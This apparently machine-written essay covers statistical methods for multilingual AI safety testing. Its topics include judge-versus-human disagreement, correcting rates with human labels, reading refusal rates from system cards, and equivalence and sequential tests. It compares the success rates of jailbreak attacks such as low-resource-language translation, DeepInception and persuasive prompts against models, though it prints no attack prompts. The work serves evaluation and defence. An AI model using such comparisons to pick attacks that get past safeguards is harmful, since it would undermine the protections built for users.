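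Ford and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which pools some quantities by treating them as draws from a common distribution and estimates the others separately. They pooled the 363 scenarios and the 18 raters. This was worthwhile because scenarios differ greatly. The odds of a successful attack are nearly six times as high for a scenario one standard deviation above average as for an average one.

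They gave each effect they wanted to compare (the gaps between languages, models and attack styles) its own weak prior instead of pooling the effects. They describe these priors as "gentle regularisation without strong shrinkage", and they call an effect credible when its 95% interval excludes zero. With dozens of intervals and so little shrinkage, this works much like a series of uncorrected tests, and Gelman and colleagues' argument doesn't apply.

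The intervals are probably also too narrow. The 52,272 ratings describe only 5,808 responses, and the statistical model has no term for the clustering of the nine ratings of each response. One of the paper's main claims is that Qwen Omni overtakes Pixtral Large as the most vulnerable model in Spanish. Attacks on Qwen succeeded in 35.6% of ratings and attacks on Pixtral in 32.0%. If the nine ratings of each response counted as one observation, the standard error of that 3.6-point gap could be as large as 2.5 points, so the reversal may be due to chance.

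The evidence that language affects the two models differently is much stronger. Pixtral's rate fell by 18.5 points from English to Spanish while Qwen's rose by 4.4, and the difference between those changes is more than six standard errors even when each response counts as one observation. Another main result, that attacks using a harmful image work better in Spanish, relies on just 63 of the 363 scenarios. Adding a term for each response, and one that lets the language gap vary across scenarios, would show how strong the evidence for that result is. Ford and colleagues have published their ratings and code, so anyone can refit the statistical model that way.

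## Scoring errors that differ by language: joint government testing and a comparison of three scorers

Ford and colleagues used native speakers to rate every response, but most multilingual tests use a language model as the judge. If the judge makes more mistakes in one language than in another, the test can show a gap even if the model is equally safe in both. Intervals, corrections for multiple comparisons and pooling don't fix this, because they treat the labels as correct.

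### A joint test in ten languages

Before February 2025, AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK ran a joint test to compare automated judges with human experts. Singapore's institute led the test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

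The full set had 699 prompts in five categories: 251 jailbreak attempts, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The teams produced over 6,000 new translations to cover English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Cantonese had only 148 of the prompts and Farsi only 248.

Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered each prompt once. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then labelled the answers, and their labels replaced the judge's where they differed. On the final labels, an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English.

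Some of the differences within the exercise are very small. On 48 privacy prompts, Japan's team found that one model gave acceptable answers 91.7% of the time in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer (44 versus 43). The team said it would need a larger set of prompts.

### Where the judge and the humans disagreed

The judge's labels differed from the human ones by more than 5% in six of the ten languages:

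| Language | Answers on which judge and humans differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

These figures also cover the judge's labels for refusals, so they are not error rates for harmful answers. The French team reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable, but disagreement on refusals in 8% of cases outside the jailbreak set. Most of the French figure therefore seems to come from refusals.

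For Japanese, the report gives enough detail to separate the two. These are the counts for 400 prompts on privacy, crime and intellectual property:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to humans | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Acceptable answers that the judge wrongly flagged | 0 of 319 | 0 of 370 |
| Refusals according to humans | 152 | 224 |
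| Refusals according to the judge | 67 | 150 |

The judge caught 51% of the unacceptable answers from one model and 37% from the other, so it understated the overall failure rate by more than half. By contrast, the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that standard judges overestimate attack success. Across all languages, disagreements most often involved answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content.

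The Japanese annotators could see the judge's labels while they worked, which may have biased their own labels towards the judge's. This may partly explain the zeros in the third row.

The judge's errors also differed in direction between languages. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer, and Farsi answers often explained first and declined later. In Kiswahili, the judge counted more refusals than the human annotators did. An automated comparison would have made the models look more likely to refuse in Kiswahili than in Farsi, partly because of the judge's errors.

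Judge errors can hide a gap between languages as well as create one. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the exercise, the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until experts reviewed them.

Human labels have the same weakness when different people label each language. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, which leaves up to a fifth to differences between annotators. Because the answers differed, 98 jailbreak attempts worked only in Korean and 29 only in English, a split far too uneven to be chance. Another 19 counted as successes only in Korean, and none only in English, because the annotators judged the answers differently. That split has an exact McNemar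 p-value of about 0.000004, so scoring differences alone could have produced a statistically significant gap.

The Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu labels each came from one person. Having several people label the same sample of translated answers would show how much their standards differ. The organisers' next exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), kept the human annotators and used two judge models instead of one. A second judge gives another point of comparison, but both can make the same mistake.

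### One attack under three scorers

The translation attack that Yong and colleagues popularized shows how large scoring differences can be. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. For the translation attack, it sent each request in the same four low-resource languages and translated the answers back into English before the scorers judged them.

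The study used three scorers. Keyword matching counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each answer a risk score. The language model Qwen3 30B, following Souly and colleagues' instructions, judged whether each answer refused and how specific and convincing it was.

Each percentage here covers 150 cases (50 requests on three models):

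| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain English requests | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under Qwen3. Under keyword matching, it raised the success rate by 83 points over plain English requests. Under Qwen3, the rate was about five points lower than for plain requests, though that difference could be chance (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.07). No scorer is always the strictest, since the classifier counted no successes for DeepInception and Qwen3 counted 56.

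Sampling error can't explain differences of this size. The Wilson interval is 91.5% to 98.2% for keyword matching and 1.0% to 6.7% for Qwen3. Each is fairly narrow, and a reader who saw only one would have no sign that anything was wrong.

The researchers read 50 answers from one of the models, Vicuna, of which the classifier had counted 40 as successes. They found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English, so at least 21 of the 40 successes were just translations. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching doesn't catch it as a refusal, and it repeats the harmful words of the request. This error inflates the success rate of the translation attack far more than those of the other attacks, which give the model little reason to translate.

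Counting an attack as successful if any of several answers is flagged increases false positives. If a scorer wrongly flags 5% of safe answers and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of four safe answers 18.5% of the time. The translation attack had four answers per request, while DeepInception had one.

Nobody checked the three scorers against careful human labels, so the study can't show which rate is closest to the truth. The scorers also define success differently, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. Changing the judge also affects small gaps, as it did for the Spanish swaps in Zhou and colleagues' study.

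### How judge errors become a gap

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of safe answers that it leaves alone. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge will flag a share *q* of all answers:

*q* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*).

The first term is the harmful answers it catches and the second is its false alarms.

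Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts in both English and Thai, and the judge catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English and 5% in Thai. The measured failure rate will be about 3% in English (2% + 0.98 × 1%) and about 7% in Thai (2% + 0.98 × 5%). Around 70% of the flagged answers in Thai will be false alarms.

If the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity in both languages, it could not create a gap between them. Subtracting one language's equation from the other's cancels the false-alarm term and leaves the true gap multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which is less than 1 for any imperfect judge.

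False alarms matter most when failures are rare, because the 5% false-alarm rate then applies to nearly all the answers. Missed failures lower the measured rate only in proportion to the true rate. At a true rate of 2%, a judge that misses half the failures lowers the result by one percentage point, while the Thai judge's false alarms raise it by almost five.

Testing more prompts makes the false gap look more convincing:

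| Prompts per language | Chance that the false gap is significant | Typical p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 0.20 |
| 500 | 82% | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.00005 |

Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't solve this. At 1,000 prompts, the typical p-value is far below even Holm's strictest threshold for twelve languages. The p-value correctly indicates that the gap isn't due to chance, but the cause is the judge.

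### Correcting the rate with human labels

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

For Thai, this gives (0.069 + 0.95 − 1)/(1 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, the true rate of 2%. English also comes out at 2%, so the false gap disappears.

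The formula requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each language, which evaluators can estimate only by having people label some of the answers. If they used the English specificity of 99% for Thai, the corrected Thai rate would be 6%, and most of the false gap would remain. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to validate judges separately for each language and cultural context.

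Even within one language, the judge's sensitivity may need to be estimated separately for each model. In Japanese it was 51% for one model (Wilson interval 40% to 61%) and 37% for the other (22% to 54%). The intervals overlap, so the judge may be equally sensitive on both models, but the data don't establish that.

Estimating a scorer's sensitivity takes many labels because it requires harmful answers, and good models give few of them. To estimate a sensitivity near 50% to within ten points either way, evaluators need about 96 harmful answers. If a model's failure rate in a language is 2%, they would have to label about 4,800 randomly chosen answers in that language to find them. Estimating specificity takes fewer labels, since almost every answer is safe.

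The estimates of sensitivity and specificity have sampling error of their own, and the corrected rate inherits it. With *n* answers scored by the judge, and separate human labels on *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ safe answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *p*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀]/(Se + Sp − 1)².

The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the test, and the other two come from estimating the judge's error rates. Dividing by (Se + Sp − 1)² increases all three terms, and the increase is larger for a less accurate judge.

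Here are the estimated gaps between Thai and English with 1,000 prompts per language, assuming that the judge's sensitivity is known to be perfect:

| Method | Estimated gap | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.9 points | 2.0 to 5.8 |
| Correction with 100 human-labelled safe answers per language | 0 | −5.2 to 5.2 |
| Correction with 1,000 human-labelled safe answers per language | 0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |

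The uncorrected interval is narrower but excludes the true value. With 100 human labels, the standard error of the Thai rate is 2.4 points, and even an unlimited number of judged prompts would only reduce it to 2.2. Adding human labels would reduce it much more than adding prompts.

With failures this rare, the correction can be worse than using human labels alone. If people label 100 random Thai answers and evaluators report the share that is harmful, the standard error is about 1.4 points. The correction can also give a negative rate, for example when the judge flags 4% of answers in a test after wrongly flagging 5% in the labelled sample.

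### Small samples and the evalstats study

Another method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the human labels. It takes the rate at which the judge flags all the answers, then adds the human rate minus the judge's rate on the answers both have labelled. If the judge flags 6.9% of all Thai answers, and in a random sample of 100 it flags seven while humans flag two, the estimate is 6.9 + 2 − 7 = 1.9%. A refined version gives the judge a weight between 0 and 1, so a poor judge has almost no influence.

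Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, adapted this method to nine common statistical tests and released them in a free software package called evalstats. In simulations with many kinds of judge bias, the corrected tests kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5% when the labelled answers were a random sample, while the same tests on raw judge scores often did not.

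High agreement between judge and humans did not prevent these false alarms. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, and call anything above 0.61 "substantial". In one simulated case with yes-or-no scores, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false alarms about 37% of the time. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90. A likely reason is that a judge with a small, steady bias and little random error agrees with people most of the time, but the small random error makes the bias easy to mistake for a real gap.

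In the joint exercise, the judge's kappa for acceptability on the first model's Japanese answers works out at 0.62, which counts as substantial agreement. That is misleading, because the judge missed half of the unacceptable answers.

In a simulated example from the paper, a judge that favors long answers hides a real improvement when a new instruction makes a model's written feedback better but shorter. On 60 items, the raw scores differ by −0.08 points out of 25, with an interval of −1.15 to 0.98. After correction using human labels on 15 items in each condition, the difference is 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32), close to the true gain of 1.5. The problem was not apparent from the agreement score of 0.83.

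How much the judge adds depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. If people label *N*ₗ of *N* answers, the corrected result is about as precise as one based on this many human labels:

*N*ₗ/(1 − ρ²(1 − *N*ₗ/*N*)).

In the Thai and English example, ρ² is about 0.66 in English and 0.28 in Thai. With 100 human labels and 1,000 answers, the judge raises the effective number of labels to about 249 in English but only 133 in Thai. The same judge and budget therefore give a less precise result in the language where the judge is weaker, and evaluators who want equal precision need to label more answers there. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when ρ² is about 0.4 or higher and not worth using when it is below 0.2.

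He recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and his software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. The labelled answers must be a random sample, and for a paired design people must label the answers to the same requests in every condition. Evaluators have to tune the judge's instructions on separate data, since a judge tuned on the labelled sample will look more accurate than it is.

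Like Bowyer and colleagues, he found that bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow on small samples. This affects the correction too, because it depends on the small labelled sample no matter how many answers the judge has scored.

For rare safety failures, 30 labels are too few. In the Thai example, there is a 55% chance that 30 random answers include no harmful ones, and a 22% chance that the judge and the humans agree on all 30. In English, where the judge makes fewer mistakes, the chance of complete agreement is 74%. When agreement is complete, the method estimates that the judge makes no errors, so it would leave the Thai rate at about 7%. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers per condition to the labelled set, one false alarm and one missed failure, and disclosing them. This adds uncertainty to the result but leaves the estimate of the judge's bias at zero, so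 only labelling more Thai answers can remove the false gap.

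## Refusal rates near 99% in every language: what developers' system cards can show

Rare failures also limit what readers can learn from the results developers publish about their own models. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and their results. Many safety rates in these cards lie between 95% and 100%, with margins of error well under one point. Despite this apparent precision, showing that a model is equally safe in every language takes thousands of prompts per language and a decision about how large a difference is acceptable.

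### One rate for seven languages

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, covering 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. (Anthropic upgraded the model in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The card gives the harmless response rate, the share of prompts for which the response did not help with the harm. This is broader than a refusal rate because an answer that discusses the topic safely also counts.

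Anthropic tested each model through the API, the interface that software developers use, without a system prompt. It also tested each model on claude.ai, its consumer chat service, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

| Setting | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 96.94% (± 0.21%) |
| claude.ai | 99.53% (± 0.08%) | 98.54% (± 0.14%) | 99.54% (± 0.07%) |

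Each figure pools all seven languages, and Anthropic gives neither the rate for each language nor the number of prompts alongside it. A pooled rate can hide a large gap between languages. If the languages had equal numbers of prompts, Fable 5.1's 5.33% failure rate on the API could mean 5.33% in every language, or 4% in six languages and 13.3% in the seventh. On claude.ai the pooled failure rate is 0.47%, so with equal numbers of prompts the highest possible rate for one language is 3.3%, with no failures in the other six.

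Anthropic's 2025 *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1, but the tests were only in English, so they can't show gaps between languages either.

### Working back from the margins

The margins provide some of the missing information. Anthropic doesn't define them beside the tables, but its results for longer conversations suggest that they are 95% intervals. In API conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 behaved appropriately 60%, 58% and 54% of the time, each ± 14%. With 50 conversations per model, these would be 30, 29 and 27 successes, and the 95% intervals would be about ± 14 points. If ± 14% were one standard error, each model would have had about 12 conversations, and no single sample size near 12 can produce all three percentages.

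Rearranging the Wald formula then gives the number of responses behind each rate:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/margin².

For both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on claude.ai, this gives about 28,000 responses, or 4,000 per language if Anthropic divided them evenly. For Opus 5 on the API it gives about 53,000, nearly twice as many. That fits Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, in which the API results combine runs with and without "thinking", a reasoning step before the answer.

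Combining the runs this way seems to treat two answers to the same prompt as independent. The Opus 4.1 figures show the same pattern. The two thinking settings have margins of 0.46 and 0.36 points, which imply about 2,800 responses each. The combined margin of 0.29 implies about 5,600. If answers to the same prompt in the two settings had a correlation of 0.5, the combined margin would be about 0.36.

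Fable 5.1's margin on the API, ± 0.73%, is much wider than the others and implies only about 3,600 responses. Anthropic does not explain the difference.

The margins also don't account for changes to the test itself. Fable 5 scored 98.51% (± 0.14%) on claude.ai in the July card and 99.54% (± 0.07%) in the September card, a difference of about 13 standard errors. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates to its evaluations. Both the prompts and the languages changed between Opus 4.1's score of 98.76% and Opus 5's 96.34%, so the fall is not evidence that the newer model is less safe. Models within one card are easier to compare. Fable 5.1's API rate is 1.67 points below Opus 5's, which is more than chance would produce even with the wide margin.

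### What a table by language would look like

Suppose Anthropic published Fable 5.1's claude.ai results by language, with 4,000 responses in each. A language at the pooled failure rate would have about 19 failures, with a Wilson interval from 0.30% to 0.74%.

If the model were equally safe in all seven languages, chance alone would still produce an average of about 13 failures in the language with the fewest and about 25 in the language with the most.

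For two languages chosen in advance, a split of about 12 failures to 26 would be significant under Fisher's test. The largest gap among all 21 pairs would have to be about 10 to 30, or 0.25% against 0.75%, to be significant with a Bonferroni correction. Readers could apply these tests to any card that reported the seven counts.

### Sample sizes for rare failures

The sample-size formula from the comparison of system prompts shows why rare failures need so many prompts. To tell a true failure rate of 1% from one of 2% with 80% power, evaluators need

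*n* = 7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98)/0.01² ≈ 2,300

prompts per language. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up slightly because the inputs have more decimal places. For forty tests with a Bonferroni correction, the threshold falls to 0.00125, which raises 1.96 to 3.23 and 7.85 to 16.6.

| True failure rates | One planned test | Forty tests, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 4,900 |
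| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 16,300 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 49,600 |

These are normal approximations. Fisher's exact test is more cautious and needs about 2,500 prompts per language in the first case.

When failures are rare, the precision of the test depends almost entirely on the number of failures. With 2,300 prompts per language and failure rates of 1% and 2%, evaluators expect 23 failures in one language and 46 in the other. If the failure rates are a tenth as high, they need about 23,500 prompts per language to expect nearly the same counts. Detecting a doubling with one planned test takes about 70 failures in total, so evaluators need more prompts to check for gaps between languages as a model becomes safer.

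Using the same requests in both languages can reduce the cost. If *d* is the share of discordant pairs and δ is the true gap, the number of requests is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (*d* − δ²)/δ².

The saving depends on how many of the requests that fail in English also fail in the other language:

| English failures that repeat in the other language | 1% and 2% | 1% and 2%, forty tests | 1% and 1.5% |
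|---|---|---|---|
| No more than by chance | 2,300 | 4,900 | 7,700 |
| Half | 1,560 | 3,300 | 4,700 |
| All | 780 | 1,640 | 1,560 |

Pairing does not reduce the number of requests if failures in the two languages are unrelated, but cuts it by two-thirds or more if every English failure repeats in the other language. GPT-4's harmful answers in 2023 overlapped across high-resource languages more than expected by chance but far from completely, so the middle row is a reasonable guess for planning. A small pilot would give a better estimate.

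### How to show that languages don't differ

Developers often want to show that a model is about equally safe in every language. Failing to find a significant gap doesn't support that claim, as Hua and West's tests on 20 words showed. Evaluators need an equivalence test, which assumes there is a large gap unless the evidence is strong enough to rule it out.

The standard method is two one-sided tests, which Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, described in 1987 for comparing generic drugs with the originals. It works like this:

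1. Before collecting data, choose a margin Δ, the largest gap that counts as negligible.
2. Test whether the true gap is below +Δ. This test passes at the 5% level if the observed gap is more than 1.645 standard errors below +Δ.
3. Test in the same way whether the true gap is above −Δ.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests pass.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The two tests need no correction because the true gap can't be both above +Δ and below −Δ. So at most one of the tests can pass wrongly, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

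Suppose two languages each had 19 failures in 4,000 responses. The observed gap in failure rates would be zero, with a standard error of 0.15 percentage points and a 90% interval from −0.25 to 0.25. That result would support a claim that the true rates differ by less than 0.3 points, but not that they differ by less than 0.2.

A plan can't rely on getting an observed gap of exactly zero. For an 80% chance of passing when the two languages are truly equal, the margin must be at least 2.93 standard errors, which is 1.645 plus 1.28. The number of prompts per language is

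*n* = 8.56 × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/Δ².

Applied to the system cards, with the sample sizes implied by their margins and an even split across seven languages, this gives the smallest margin each test could support for one pair of languages:

| Model and setting | Pooled failure rate | Implied responses per language | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 0.47% | 4,000 | 0.45 points |
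| Opus 5, claude.ai | 1.46% | 4,000 | 0.8 points |
| Opus 5, API | 3.66% | 7,600 | 0.9 points |
| Fable 5.1, API | 5.33% | 520 | 4.1 points |

The sample behind Fable 5.1's claude.ai rate could therefore support the claim that the rate in Hindi, for example, is within half a percentage point of the rate in English. But the failure rate is also about half a point, so the claim would still be true if the model failed about twice as often in Hindi.

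To claim that none of forty languages differs from English by more than Δ, evaluators must show it for every language. They therefore don't need the stricter threshold that a search for gaps would require, because if one language does exceed the margin, its own test has at most a 5% chance of missing that. Testing more languages does reduce power, since all forty tests have to pass. At a failure rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, an 80% chance of passing takes about 6,800 prompts for one language and, if the tests are independent, about 15,500 per language for all forty.

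Evaluators who only want to show that no language is worse than English can drop the test against −Δ and use about a quarter fewer prompts. The remaining test can't rule out that English is the weak language, as it was for Grok.

### The margin is a judgement about harm

To approve a generic drug, regulators generally require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its absorption to the original drug's to lie between 80% and 125%. AI safety testing has no such standard margin, and no calculation can supply one, because the margin depends on how much extra harm is tolerable.

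How large a gap is acceptable depends on the number of users and the kind of harm. If people send a model a million harmful requests in Hindi, a margin of 0.45 points allows 4,500 more harmful answers than the English rate would. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal substances. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic says that its grading is deliberately conservative and that many such answers discouraged drug use. A half-point gap made up of these answers may be tolerable, but the same gap in instructions for a biological weapon would not be.

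Evaluators could therefore set a separate margin for each kind of harm, but the samples in the cards are too small. Splitting 4,000 responses per language among 16 policy areas leaves 250 in each, which could support a margin of about 1.8 points at a failure rate of 0.47%. For a harm that the model helps with 0.1% of the time, a margin of 0.1 points would require about 17,000 prompts per language.

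Whether the margin is a difference or a ratio also matters. A fixed margin of half a percentage point is strict for a model that fails 5% of the time but loose for one that fails 0.1% of the time, which could then fail six times as often in one language as in another. With a ratio, showing that no language fails more than 1.5 times as often as English takes a very large number of prompts when failures are rare, even if the extra harm is tiny.

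Setting the margin after seeing the results makes the test meaningless, because some margin will always be wide enough to contain the interval. Statisticians can tell a developer how many prompts each margin would require. People who can judge the harm should decide which margin is acceptable, and publish their choice and reasons before the test.

### Forty languages on a fixed budget

Few evaluators can run 4,900 prompts in each of forty languages. Most languages probably don't need that many, and a screening round can show which ones do.

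Suppose a team can collect at most 60,000 responses across forty languages other than English. English prompts need no translation, so assume the team has already tested English enough to treat its failure rate as known, at 1%. The true failure rate is also 1% in 36 of the forty languages and 2% in the other four. The team is looking only for languages with higher failure rates than English.

With a single round, each language gets 1,500 prompts. After a Bonferroni correction for forty tests, a language needs 29 failures for its result to be significant. A language with a true failure rate of 2% would average 30, so the test would detect it only about 60% of the time.

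With two rounds, the team could spend the same budget like this:

1. Test every language on 750 requests and flag any language with 11 or more failures.
2. Divide the other 30,000 responses among the flagged languages, using requests that played no part in the screening.
3. Correct only for the number of flagged languages.

The screening would flag a language with a true rate of 1% 14% of the time, so it would flag about five of the 36 safe languages. It would flag a language with a true rate of 2% about 88% of the time. That leaves eight or nine languages for the second round, with about 3,300 new requests each. With nine languages, the corrected threshold would be about 50 failures. A language with a true rate of 2% would average 66 failures and reach the threshold 98% of the time. Its overall chance of being flagged and then confirmed is about 87%, compared with 60% for the single round.

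The team should write all the requests first and then split them at random between the rounds. Otherwise the second set may be easier to attack than the first, as Wei and colleagues' probably was.

The second round also makes human checking practical. Native speakers could read every answer the judge marks as harmful, perhaps 70 or so per language, and remove the false alarms, but they would not find the harmful answers the judge missed.

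An unflagged language may still be unsafe. A language with seven failures out of 750 has a Wilson interval that extends to 1.9%, and the screening would miss about one in eight languages with a true failure rate of 2%. The team should report unflagged languages as "not flagged" and publish their counts.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Results arrive gradually, and evaluators are tempted to stop once a gap becomes significant. Stopping this way raises the false-alarm rate of an ordinary test. If there is no true gap and the team tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. With twenty batches it is about 25%, and it keeps rising with more checks.

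One solution is to set stricter thresholds for a fixed number of checks, as clinical trials do. Another, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every response and works like a series of bets.

The team starts each flagged language with a score of 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 2, which is the ratio of the two failure rates (2%/1%). Each safe response multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

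0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 0.02 + 0.98 = 1.

The score is then like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 180 chance of ever reaching 180 dollars, however long they play. If their chance were better, they would end up with more than one dollar on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. The team can therefore check the score after every response and declare a gap the first time it reaches 180. With nine flagged languages, the chance of a false alarm in at least one of them is at most 9/180, or 5%. In general, the threshold is 20 times the number of languages in the round.

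After 1,000 responses with 20 failures, the score would be about 50, so the test would continue. With 22 failures it would be about 204, and the test would stop.

The team can also stop testing a language that looks safe. If the true rate were 2%, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 1/20, so dropping the language at that point loses little power. Dropping a language never adds false alarms.

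These rules greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. On average, the score reaches 180 after about 1,400 responses in a language with a true rate of 2%, and falls to 1/20 after about 960 in one with a true rate of 1%.

| Design | Responses used | Chance of confirming a language with a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 60,000 | 60% |
| Two rounds, fixed size | 60,000 | 87% |
| Two rounds, early stopping | about 40,000 on average | at least 84% |

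The team could use the savings for a larger screening round, since that is where most of the missed languages are missed. It should still cap the number of responses per language, because at a true rate of 1.5% the score drifts up and down with almost no trend and the test could run for a very long time. If a language reaches the cap without a decision, the team can report the result as inconclusive and give the interval.

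The method assumes independent responses, so each request should count only once, however often it is repeated or reworded. It also requires a known English rate. A paired version avoids that requirement by using only the requests that fail in one language but not the other. The score is multiplied by 1.5 when a request fails only in Thai and by 0.5 when it fails only in English. If the two languages are equally safe, each outcome is equally likely, so the average multiplier is again 1. With nine languages in the round, 17 Thai-only failures and 2 English-only failures would give a score of about 246 and confirm the gap, while 16 and 2 would give 164 and the test would continue.

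Early stopping distorts the estimated size of a gap. A test tends to stop just after an unlucky run of failures, so a language that stops at 22 failures in 1,000 responses probably has a true failure rate below 2.2%. A developer who needs an accurate estimate of the rate, for example to compare it with a published margin, can send the model a fixed number of further requests and report the failure rate on those alone.
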